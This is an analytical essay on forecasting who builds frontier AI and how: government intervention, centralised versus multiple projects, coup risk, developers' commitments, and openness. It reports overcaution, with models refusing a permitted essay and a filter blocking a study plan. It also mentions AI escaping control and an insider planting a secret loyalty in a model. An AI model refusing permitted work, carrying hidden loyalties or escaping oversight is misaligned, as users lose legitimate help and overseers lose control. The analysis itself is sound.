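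Intelsat shows that countries can build an important technology together, but its position did not last. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, it faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and became a private company in 2001. The paper's plan for an international AGI project would forbid members to train frontier models outside it, but China might never join. Predicting whether such a project would end the race therefore also requires predicting China's decision.

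### Leung's model of states, firms and researchers

No state or joint project is known to have built frontier AI, so the best evidence about how governments will behave comes from other technologies. In *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) looks for a common pattern in what she calls strategic general purpose technologies, which have many uses, great economic value and serious consequences for national security.

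In Leung's model, the state wants economic growth, military strength and protection from the technology's dangers. Firms want profit, and researchers want to pursue their research. The technology goes through three phases. At first it is a promising area of science, and the state pays for most of the work because private investors find it too uncertain. Once the technology can make money, firms take over the funding and become better at developing it than universities or government laboratories. By the third phase, a few large firms dominate the market and come into conflict with the state, often after a shocking accident or misuse.

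In the later phases, the state and the firms depend on each other but want different things. The state needs the firms' technology for its armed forces and wants to keep it from its enemies, while the firms want to sell it around the world. By this time the state has lost its advantage in money and expertise, but only the state can make laws, so it uses that power.

Leung compared the model with three American cases. In aerospace, defence money paid for the early work, private investment grew after the Cold War, and fear of China later led Congress to restrict satellite exports. In biotechnology, a Supreme Court ruling allowing patents on living organisms encouraged companies to invest, and the 2001 anthrax attacks led to much tighter rules on research. In cryptography, the National Security Agency tried to stop academics from publishing, promoted weak encryption standards and supported export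 controls. In all three, private money became more important as the technology matured, and the government restricted exports.

The cases also showed where the model was too simple. The government kept its influence over aerospace firms for longer because it was their most important customer. Biotechnology began with civilian research, so the government put economic growth first and worried about security much later. Leung had expected the public to punish firms for helping the state, but this mattered mainly to well-known consumer companies. Apple and Google publicly refused to give users' data to the National Security Agency, while less visible companies that ran the networks cooperated.

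Leung refined the model while studying these cases, so its fit with them is weak evidence that it can predict anything. Her 2019 predictions about AI are a fairer test. She predicted that AI firms would face growing legal constraints, particularly through export controls; that some firms would willingly sell to the military while others refused; and that researchers would lose influence. She presented the first prediction as a challenge to the popular idea that AI companies were too big to regulate.

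### De facto licensing in 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told the national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and to design a framework under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to their models for review up to 30 days before release. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* quotes a clause saying that the order does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". According to Just Security, the president could not have created a compulsory system this way anyway, because the order relied on no existing statute and Congress had passed no new one.

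Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Export law can cover giving controlled technology to a foreigner, even one in the United States. The government banned foreigners from using the new Claude Fable 5, an episode the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. A company that offers a model to the public can't easily tell which users are foreign, so such a ban is close to a shutdown. The models became available again on July 1.

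The legal basis for the order to Anthropic was doubtful. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, export law is a strained fit, and the Trump administration had itself rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts".

On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's objection that this should not become "the long-term default". In early August the administration reportedly finished its model-review framework but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto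 Licensing System* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already argued in June that the supposedly voluntary programme was in practice an involuntary licensing system.

Leung's prediction about export controls was correct, and specific enough that it could have failed. It also predicted the administration's actions better than the administration's own statements did. Trump's officials had made opposition to AI regulation central to their policy, but Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes them as intervening case by case without clear rules. The broader prediction that constraints would increase deserves less credit, since it had no date and almost any new rule would have fulfilled it.

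In June, export controls on Anthropic's models took effect within days, although Leung had expected such controls to work poorly on AI software because they had worked poorly on encryption. The difference is probably that people could copy encryption programs, whereas Anthropic's models ran on computers it controlled. If the company had published the weights, the Commerce Department could not have withdrawn them.

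The second prediction was partly right. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. But Anthropic had not refused to work with the military, which, Segal notes, was using its Claude model to support operations in Iran at the time. The dispute was about the terms of sale, and Leung's division of firms into the willing and the unwilling does not account for a company that sells to the military with conditions.

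It is too early to judge the prediction about researchers. The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July may have influenced the company heads who backed a slowdown in September, or both groups may have had the same worries independently. Leung's model also defines researchers as people at universities and non-profit organisations, although much of her evidence about AI concerns company employees, who have different kinds of influence.

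### Was it the model or the company?

Observers disagree about why Anthropic had to withdraw its models in June. The Foundation for American Innovation attributes the decision to security fears. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects the administration was mainly continuing its feud with Anthropic and was not very frightened by the model.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If security was the reason, the next model that is very good at hacking will face restrictions, whoever builds it. If the feud was the reason, a forecaster needs to know which companies the administration dislikes. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration, and its next model faced restrictions anyway, which supports the first explanation. But OpenAI received a request before release, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw models that people were already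 using. Two cases are too few to tell whether this difference shows favouritism or only that officials had learned from the first case to act earlier.

A system without published rules also makes favouritism easier. In May the James Madison Institute, an American think tank, had warned that if the White House vetted models before release, it could demand concessions from companies whose revenue depended on its approval. The framework's secrecy makes such demands harder to detect, because outsiders can't check a decision against the standard it is supposed to follow.

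### The government project that has not appeared

Some forecasters expected the US government to go much further. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that it would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, included a US national project among its four main scenarios and doubted that a light-touch approach to private companies could last.

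By December 2026 the light-touch approach had largely gone, but the national project had not replaced it. Companies still own and train the leading models, and the government intervenes when a model is ready for release. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, so his forecast could still come true. But the events of 2026 show that a government can become deeply involved in frontier AI without building any itself.

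A possible reason is that, by the third phase of Leung's model, the state has lost most of its technical capacity but kept its power to make rules. Blocking a release takes far fewer engineers than training a model. If the US government can get military access through contracts and control releases through export law, it has less reason to take over the companies. That could change if it believed a rival was about to overtake the companies.

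### One project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how combining all Western AGI development into a single project, probably under close American government control, would affect racing, security and power.

Combining Western AI development into one project would remove competition among Western developers and so reduce the pressure to cut corners. But the benefit might be modest, because regulation could also restrain separate companies, and competition sometimes encourages companies to publish safety research or expose each other's mistakes. The effect on the race with China is even less clear. Pooling the West's computing power might give the project a longer lead and more time to be careful. But China could respond by combining its own efforts, and a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it politically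 hard to pause.

Whether a single project would be more secure is similarly uncertain. It would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but thieves would have more reason to attack it. If it grew larger than all the separate projects combined, it might also have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought thinks a single project would make the weights harder to steal but more tempting, and would probably protect them better from criminals than from China.

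The argument for one project is stronger if a single failure anywhere could be catastrophic. If five projects each have a 10% chance of building an AI that escapes human control, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, compared with 10% for one equally careful project. But the five projects would probably use similar methods, so their failures would tend to coincide and the true figure would be below 41%. If one of the five found convincing evidence that the usual training methods were dangerous, it could also warn the rest, whereas a single project that missed the problem would have nobody to correct it.

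Forethought worries mainly that a single project would gain too much power. It would have no Western competitor selling a similar model to the rest of the world, so it could keep its best systems for itself. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice if it misused them. The government could require the project to share access and accept independent checks, but could also remove those requirements later. If several companies were competing instead, any that stopped selling to customers would lose them to the others. Forethought therefore tentatively concludes that centralisation would do more harm than good.

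*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the dangers differently but describes a similar trade-off. It rates the risk of losing control of AI as high under both a US national project and light-touch private development. In its ratings, the national project has a lower risk of misuse by terrorists and other outsiders, but a higher risk of war and of lasting authoritarian rule. Someone who fears home-made biological weapons more than dictatorship could accept all these ratings and still prefer the national project.

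Forethought also thinks that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters much more than the choice between them. On this view, the number of projects explains less than half of the variance in outcomes. A forecaster would learn more from finding out whether a project had independent oversight than whether it had competitors.

High training costs alone would limit the number of projects, but not necessarily to one, so they don't make the debate pointless, contrary to what some people think. Suppose training a frontier model costs $100 billion and such models bring in $250 billion in total. Two equal projects would earn $125 billion each and cover their costs, while three would earn about $83 billion each and lose money. Competition would probably lower prices and reduce the total.

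### Centralisation and who gains from it

In the RAND study *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe centralisation of development as a crucial determinant of which countries gain from AGI. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 26 experts and wrote eight scenarios, four with centralised development and four without.

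Each half of the set includes one scenario in which the United States gains, one in which its adversaries gain, one in which both lose power, and one in which development stops. Because both halves include the same outcomes, the scenarios are not evidence that centralisation helps one country more than another. Pavel and colleagues also chose the scenarios for their impact, not their likelihood, so counting them would not show which outcomes are more likely.

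Centralisation does change who holds power within these outcomes. One country can gain a large advantage over all the others if development is centralised, whereas if it is spread out, a coalition of countries may share control, or non-state groups may become powerful enough to threaten states. Knowing that development will be centralised might therefore help a forecaster predict how unequal the result will be, but not which country will hold the most power.

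The inequality could be more extreme than one country's advantage over others. One note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that if AI improved itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, whether or not anyone had planned it.

### When a few people are enough

Leaders who want to seize power usually need help from soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work instead. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* makes the same point about government, where one wicked official can do only limited harm but an AI system could eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy.

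A simple calculation shows why the character of whoever is in charge would then matter more. Suppose a leader tries to seize power with probability a, needs the help of k people, and each of them independently refuses with probability r. The attempt succeeds only if nobody refuses, so the chance of a successful coup is

a(1 − r)^k.

With r at 5%, two leaders who differ only in how likely they are to try would produce these risks:

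| People who must help | Leader with a 1% chance of trying | Leader with a 20% chance of trying |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.006% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 17% |

When the leader needs 100 people, a coup is so unlikely that it hardly matters who the leader is. When three are enough, replacing the ambitious leader with the cautious one lowers the risk by 16 percentage points. Real people don't decide independently, since one refusal may encourage others and a coup that looks likely to succeed attracts supporters. But the choice of leader should still matter more when fewer people are needed.

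Forethought thinks that a single AGI project would increase this danger. Such a project could keep its most capable systems to itself more easily than a company with competitors could. Someone inside it might also give the AI a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve everyone but favoured one person when it mattered. With several projects, more independent experts could find such a loyalty, and a group that took over one project would still face others with similar systems.

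### American and Chinese developers

A developer's nationality has been a good predictor of its access to chips. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing performance in clusters of AI chips and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. Parrack more recently estimated America's advantage at about nine to one. American export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, so even a rich Chinese developer can't match American access just by spending more. If the United States lifted the controls, nationality would predict access to chips less well.

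The leading Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their models, while the leading American ones mostly don't. But Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, so nationality has never perfectly predicted release policy. The pattern may partly reflect which developers are behind the leaders rather than which country they are in.

A developer's nationality does not reliably predict where its researchers come from. According to Segal, China trains nearly half of the world's top AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. An American company may therefore depend on Chinese-born staff, and restrictions on foreigners could hurt it more than its Chinese rivals.

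Nationality is also less useful than it used to be for predicting whether the state can stop a release. The Chinese government can veto AI products and decide what content they may produce. Until June 2026, a forecaster could reasonably have assumed that an American company would release its models when it chose, but that assumption then failed twice in a month.

The two systems still differ. Segal writes that the Communist Party is clearly in command of China's technology firms, even though their interests don't always match. Anthropic could fight the Pentagon's decision in court and criticise the government publicly. These rights affect how long a restriction lasts and what a company can demand in return, but they didn't keep Fable 5 available in June.

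China has an official policy of moving civilian technology into its armed forces, while the United States relies more on contracts. Yet a private American company's objections did not keep its models out of military operations. The American military was using Claude even while the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic, its developer.

### Replacing the name with a property

A developer's computing power is a better guide to what it can build than whether it is a company or a government project. Its sources of revenue and the laws that apply to its data centres help predict how far a government can pressure it. Aerospace firms gave in to the US government for decades because they needed its contracts, and an AI company that depended on military sales would be in much the same position.

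A government can withdraw models after release only if the developer keeps them on its own computers. How soon customers get access depends partly on whether the developer has close competitors. The number of people inside or outside the organisation who could refuse an improper order predicts the danger of a coup better than whether the organisation calls itself public or private.

Once a forecaster knows these things, the developer's name usually adds little, except when a few people have a lot of discretion. For example, an official's dislike of one company can determine which model disappears from the market, and if three people are enough to seize power, it matters a great deal who they are.

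## What developers want, and whether their stated goals predict what they do

When a few people have a lot of discretion, it helps to know what they want. A developer's goals can mean three different things, and each might predict something different. The mission it declares might predict how much speed or profit it will give up for safety. The incentives that its owners and legal structure create might predict whether anyone will stop a profitable release. The behaviour it writes down for its models might predict what they do when a user asks for something questionable.

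The leading developers' missions are too similar to predict how their actions will differ. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Yet in early 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, while OpenAI accepted a Pentagon deal.

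### OpenAI's changes of structure

OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015 because they wanted to develop AGI for humanity and not for private profit. They knew this would be expensive but thought donations would cover it, as OpenAI (2025) explained in a letter to California's attorney general. OpenAI's charter states that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI affects society. Anyone who accepts that has a charitable reason to spend as much as commercial rivals do.

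In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI promised at the time that its mission would come before investors' returns. The subsidiary's operating agreement made this a legal duty, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the company's later restructuring.

In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another executive reportedly told Helen Toner, one of the directors, that she had violated her duties by voting to dismiss him. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* points out that her duty was to humanity rather than to shareholders, which makes it easier for directors to justify decisions that are good for safety but bad for profits. Within days, however, most of the staff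 had threatened to leave and Altman was back, so a forecast based only on the board's legal powers would have been wrong. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist, attributes this kind of staff power to scarcity. One expert estimated that perhaps 100 people knew how to make a state-of-the-art model.

OpenAI then proposed a structure in which the non-profit would no longer oversee the business. It changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to. Since October 28, 2025, the business has been a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.

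Under the conditions listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation can also halt a release even if it meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the result much better than the original proposal, though still contrary to the charitable mission.

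The people who are supposed to enforce these conditions also have reasons to be lenient. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also joined the company's board, though one of them was due to leave that board within a year. The Foundation owned 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion, so blocking a profitable model would cost the Foundation money.

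Microsoft, which owns about 27% of OpenAI, has its own incentives. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until independent experts verify that OpenAI has built AGI, or until 2030, whichever comes first. Fletcher and Khan argue that it would be rational for OpenAI never to declare AGI, because this would reopen its relationship with Microsoft. But the 2025 terms seem to give OpenAI some reason to declare it early, since Microsoft would then lose those rights.

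In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Altman had already called this the most likely path, given how much capital the company needed. OpenAI had also cited its need for capital when it restructured in 2019 and 2025. A forecaster could have predicted the direction of all three changes from the expected cost of the research, without considering OpenAI's mission. The mission still mattered in 2025, because it gave the attorneys general legal grounds to demand conditions.

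### Anthropic's trust and its safety policy

Dario and Daniela Amodei and several other senior researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation in February 2021. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors. Under the share-sale plan, the seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company indefinitely because they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the founders' aims predict Anthropic's conduct better than the Trust's do.

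Anthropic's most detailed promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, and the safeguards a model would need before crossing each one. Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and California, New York and the European Union have since required developers to publish such frameworks.

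In May 2025 Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards the policy called for, including filters that block requests about chemical and biological weapons. Earlier that month, it had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but slower laboratory studies were inconclusive, so it could not show convincingly that the models had crossed a threshold. Second, governments had done less than it hoped. Third, a single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for more capable models. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also told Business Insider that competition had increased.

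In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. Since October 2024, a footnote in the old policy had allowed the company to weaken its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but concluded that it was better to be honest than to retain a promise that Anthropic would not keep. The new policy left existing safeguards in place, but it made protecting model weights against theft by governments a recommendation for the whole industry instead of something Anthropic would do regardless.

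### Promises and later conduct

| Commitment | Later conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019: the non-profit controls the business | OpenAI proposed to end this, then kept it after two attorneys general intervened | Kept under pressure |
| OpenAI, 2019: the mission comes before returns | Since 2025, directors must ignore shareholders' interests only on safety and security | Narrowed |
| OpenAI, 2023: a four-year programme on aligning highly capable AI | OpenAI dissolved the team, called Superalignment, within a year | Broken |
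| Anthropic, 2023: stricter safeguards for more dangerous models | In use since May 2025 | Kept, after narrowing |
| Anthropic, 2023: a pause if safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic removed this in February 2026 | Dropped |
| Anthropic, 2025: reports on the risk of sabotage by models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5 | It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 | Kept |
| Anthropic, February 2026: new research projects on extreme security | It had launched them by April 2 | Kept |

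Anthropic appears so often partly because it publishes a dated log of its policy, where it also admits small failures, such as finishing one round of tests three days late in 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). Counting broken promises would favor companies that make none.

Counting kept promises is not much better, because some promises require little sacrifice. Suppose a forecaster thinks a developer is equally likely to care about safety or only about its image. If the developer would keep such a promise 95% of the time if it cares about safety and 90% of the time if it doesn't, seeing the promise kept raises the forecaster's probability that it cares from 50% to only 51%. A promise that requires more sacrifice is better evidence. If a developer that cares would keep it 50% of the time and one that doesn't would keep it 10% of the time, the probability rises to 83% if the promise is kept and falls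 to 36% if it is broken.

Publishing a report demands little of a developer compared with stopping development. Anthropic's promise to pause was its most demanding in the table, and Anthropic dropped it before having to act on it. OpenAI's four-year programme was also demanding, because it competed with products for staff and computing power, and the programme's leaders publicly blamed product pressure for its end.

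### Early decisions with large effects

Fletcher and Khan look for early decisions that had large effects later. In 2020 OpenAI sold access to its language model GPT-3 but kept the weights private. It gave safety as the reason, but the decision also turned the model into a commercial asset. Fletcher and Khan suggest that later open-weight models, such as Meta's, were in effect a response. One of their hypotheses is that safety work can both slow releases and give a company an excuse to keep its weights closed. When safety and profit favour the same decision, a forecaster can learn little from it about which one mattered.

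Google's early choices are more informative because the two goals conflicted. By 2021 Google had a working conversational system, LaMDA, but held it back over concerns about safety and Google's reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached 100 million users in two months. Google then rushed out a rival, Bard, under conditions it had earlier judged inadequate. A factual error in Bard's promotional video cut Google's market value by $100 billion in a day.

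Fletcher and Khan conjecture that if Google had released LaMDA in mid-2021, the industry would now be unrecognisable and Anthropic would probably not exist. The claim about Anthropic needs explanation, since by their own account Anthropic had already started in February 2021. Anthropic might have failed to raise money, but that is a different claim.

A founder's public statements can also be a poor guide to what the founder will do. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4. By July he had started xAI to build a competitor. Fletcher and Khan treat the letter as a competitive move. They can't know his motives, but anyone who predicted from the letter that Musk would stay out of the race would have been wrong within four months.

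### How written rules enter a model

A developer can describe how its models should behave in either a constitution, which is mostly a set of principles, or a more detailed specification with rules and examples. The document affects the model only through training. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model writes an answer, criticises it using a principle and revises it, and the developer trains the model on the revised answers. A model then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and these judgements provide the reward for reinforcement learning.

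Other methods use the specification more directly. Developers can break the specification into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response contains profanity, and combine the answers into a reward. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about the specification before it responds. All these methods depend on judgements about particular cases, so an unclear rule can produce inconsistent training.

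In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases that the rules don't settle. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had models write requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. One request asked for a paragraph telling a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its computing costs. The team gave more than 410,000 of these requests to twelve models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI.

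Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). Disagreement was the standard deviation of the twelve scores on whichever of the two values divided the models more, and 1.5 or above counted as high. For example, the standard deviation would be exactly 1.5 if six models strongly favoured a value and the other six were neutral. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced high disagreement.

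Some of these differences corresponded to the developer. Ethical responsibility was more common in Claude models, emotional depth in Google's Gemini, and efficiency in OpenAI's models. Some models expressed business effectiveness 4.5 times as often as others, but with no clear pattern by developer. The study included only one model each from Google and xAI, so its results can't show whether those models' values are typical of their developers. Comparisons between Claude and its rivals need some caution because some of the researchers worked at Anthropic and the list of values came from conversations with Claude.

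### When models break their own developer's rules

Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification because it was the only detailed one available to the public at the time. All five models complied with the specification on 76% of a random sample of the requests, but on only 18% of the requests where the models disagreed strongly. All five failed on 1% of the random sample and 5% of the requests with strong disagreement. The requests were deliberately difficult, so the models probably comply more often on ordinary ones.

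Some failures came from rules that contradict each other. For example, a model that follows the rule to assume good intentions may give out risky information, but refusing may break that rule. In other cases, the models all departed from the specification in the same way. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification put no topic off limits. The three models that judged compliance agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, so some apparent violations are disagreements about what the rules mean.

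A model's behaviour may also come from something other than its training. Claude 4 Opus refused to suggest a study plan for synthetic biology because of a separate filter Anthropic had added to block dangerous requests. Someone who had read only the model's rules would not have expected this refusal.

Political attitudes provide another test. For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They then showed each model its own description in a new conversation and asked how favourable it was. Compared with American models answering in English, Chinese models answering in Chinese were less favourable towards Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and more favourable towards many Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

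Models from the same country also differed by company. Google's model was more favourable to figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, and xAI's to those associated with national sovereignty. In China, Alibaba's model seemed to be aimed at an international audience and Baidu's at the domestic market. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to xAI's than to Google's, which few people would have guessed from the companies' stated aims. Even the same model gave different answers depending on the language of the question. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, so despite the paper's title, their results don't show that developers intended these differences.

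Musk promoted xAI's Grok as "anti-woke" and backed Donald Trump in 2024. Yet when an undecided voter in Zhang and colleagues' test asked for a one-sided recommendation, Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris. The team picked out this single answer because it was unusual, but it shows that a founder's opinions don't automatically pass into the model.

A developer's intentions predict its models' behaviour fairly well when a rule is clear and nothing conflicts with it, but much less well when the model has to weigh one value against another. This seriously limits forecasts about an AI transition, because systems that do most research and office work will often have to make such trade-offs.

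### Goals under pressure

The companies' record can be read in two ways. Sceptics think companies set aside their goals whenever they face financial or competitive pressure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business. The dropped pause, the end of OpenAI's four-year programme and the rushed release of Bard all fit this view.

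Others think goals matter when a developer has slack, meaning time or money it can spend without falling behind. Google held LaMDA back when no rival had a comparable product. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, when GPT-4 had a comfortable lead on the Epoch index, and dissolved it in May 2024, less than three months after losing that lead. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, shortly before it delayed its next training run by six weeks. The timing fits this view, but each case has other possible explanations. For example, the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman may have contributed to the end of the Superalignment team.

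Neither reading fits Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon well. The company refused despite heavy pressure and lost government business. Fletcher and Khan note that Claude then rose to the top of the App Store, and they can't tell whether Anthropic acted on principle, for publicity or to get a better deal. In the same month, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. A forecaster who assumed the company was simply principled or simply commercial would have got one of these decisions wrong.

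We would learn more from what developers do when the pressure eases than from more retreats under pressure, because both readings predict those retreats. Under its new policy, Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The sceptics will have a strong case if it gains a clear lead and still doesn't protect its weights against theft by governments. If it uses the lead to protect them, its stated goals will have predicted something that its commercial incentives did not.

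Similarly, if OpenAI's safety committee stops a profitable model that the company's risk thresholds would allow, that would show that the non-profit's control has real effects. A long period without such a decision would be harder to interpret, since the committee might be timid, or OpenAI might be careful enough that the committee has no reason to step in.

Selling shares to the public will add to the pressure. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) points out that "Don't Be Evil" was in Google's 2004 prospectus but was not legally binding. A public benefit corporation must legally consider its purpose, but its directors have wide freedom to decide what counts as a benefit. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

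The best evidence would come from comparing developers with different goals but similar leads over competitors, finances and legal duties. If they kept making the same decisions, a forecaster could ignore what they say they want. The comparison is difficult because a company's goals also affect who invests in it and who works there, and therefore how much freedom it has to act on those goals.

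## Open and closed development

Openness is easier to observe than goals, because anyone can check whether a company has published its research or its models. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Bostrom asked whether the world would benefit if AI developers shared more. His answer depends on what they share, since a company can publish its safety methods and keep its code secret, or the reverse.

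| What a developer shares | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety techniques | Outsiders can check and improve them | They may give away other secrets | Good, now and later |
| Goals and governance | Builds trust and favours projects with widely shared aims | Little | Generally good |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Governments and the public can prepare | May intensify the race | Mixed |
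| Scientific ideas and source code | Cheaper products and probably faster progress | More rivals close to the leader | Good now, risky near the end of a race |
| Data | Much the same as for code | Privacy, as well as the dangers of sharing code | Similar to code, but often less important |

Using an idea or a program doesn't use it up, so in the short run free publication lets more people benefit at almost no cost. Over several years, companies that can't profit from their ideas may invest less in finding new ones. They would still have some reasons to invest, because a company can give software away to help sell a product that works with it, and researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Bostrom's best guess is that one developer voluntarily becoming more open would speed up progress, while a rule forcing every developer to do so could speed it up or slow it down.

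Safety research benefits more from outside criticism than most work does. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get less objective feedback on safety. Bostrom notes that an unusually careful group might do better without outsiders, but that most groups will think they are unusually careful. Openness about goals also helps by reducing enmity between rivals.

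The value of a faster transition depends on whose interests count. Nearly 1% of the population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want advanced AI soon if it could greatly extend lives. Someone who gives future generations equal weight would accept a long delay to make a catastrophe slightly less likely.

### From shared code to less time for safety

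If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More developers can then build systems close to the best, and the leader's advantage shrinks. Bostrom imagines that making a system safe takes six months of extra work after everything else is finished. A leader that is eight months ahead can do the work and still be first. If publication cuts its lead to three months, doing the work means letting another developer go first, perhaps one that will skip it. A leader with a smaller advantage is also less able to take precautions that make its system slower or weaker without falling behind. More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

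Most of what developers publish years before the race ends would have spread by then anyway, so a project could in principle start open and close later. But a developer that keeps the option to close can't use its openness as a promise to share advanced AI. OpenAI's history supports this. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, recounts that OpenAI said at its founding in 2015 that it would encourage its researchers to publish code and share any patents with the world. It released GPT-1 with code and weights, released GPT-2 in stages, and kept GPT-3 closed.

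Bostrom's list does not include model weights, which are now central to the debate. Weights contain the result of a training run, so a developer that publishes them gives away the benefit of its computing power as well as its ideas. But people who download them may be unable to build the next model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Publishing weights therefore does more to equalise the use of AI than the ability to develop it.

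### Who gains power from openness

Openness also makes it harder for one developer to keep the benefits of advanced AI to itself. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. He argued that if everyone has AI, no small group can have a superpower that others lack.

Bostrom illustrates the effect on small groups with a simple model. Suppose that building advanced AI takes k key ideas, and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. A group of n researchers working in secret for y years then finds all of them with probability

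(1 − e^(−rny))^k.

If ry is 0.1, one researcher has about a 10% chance of finding a given idea, and a group of ten has a 63% chance. If building the AI requires five ideas that are all secret, the group is about 13,000 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If other people have published four of the five, the group is less than seven times as likely to succeed. Openness therefore helps small groups, including any that want to seize power, when ideas are the bottleneck. It favours whoever can afford the most chips, mostly existing governments and large companies, when the bottleneck is computing power.

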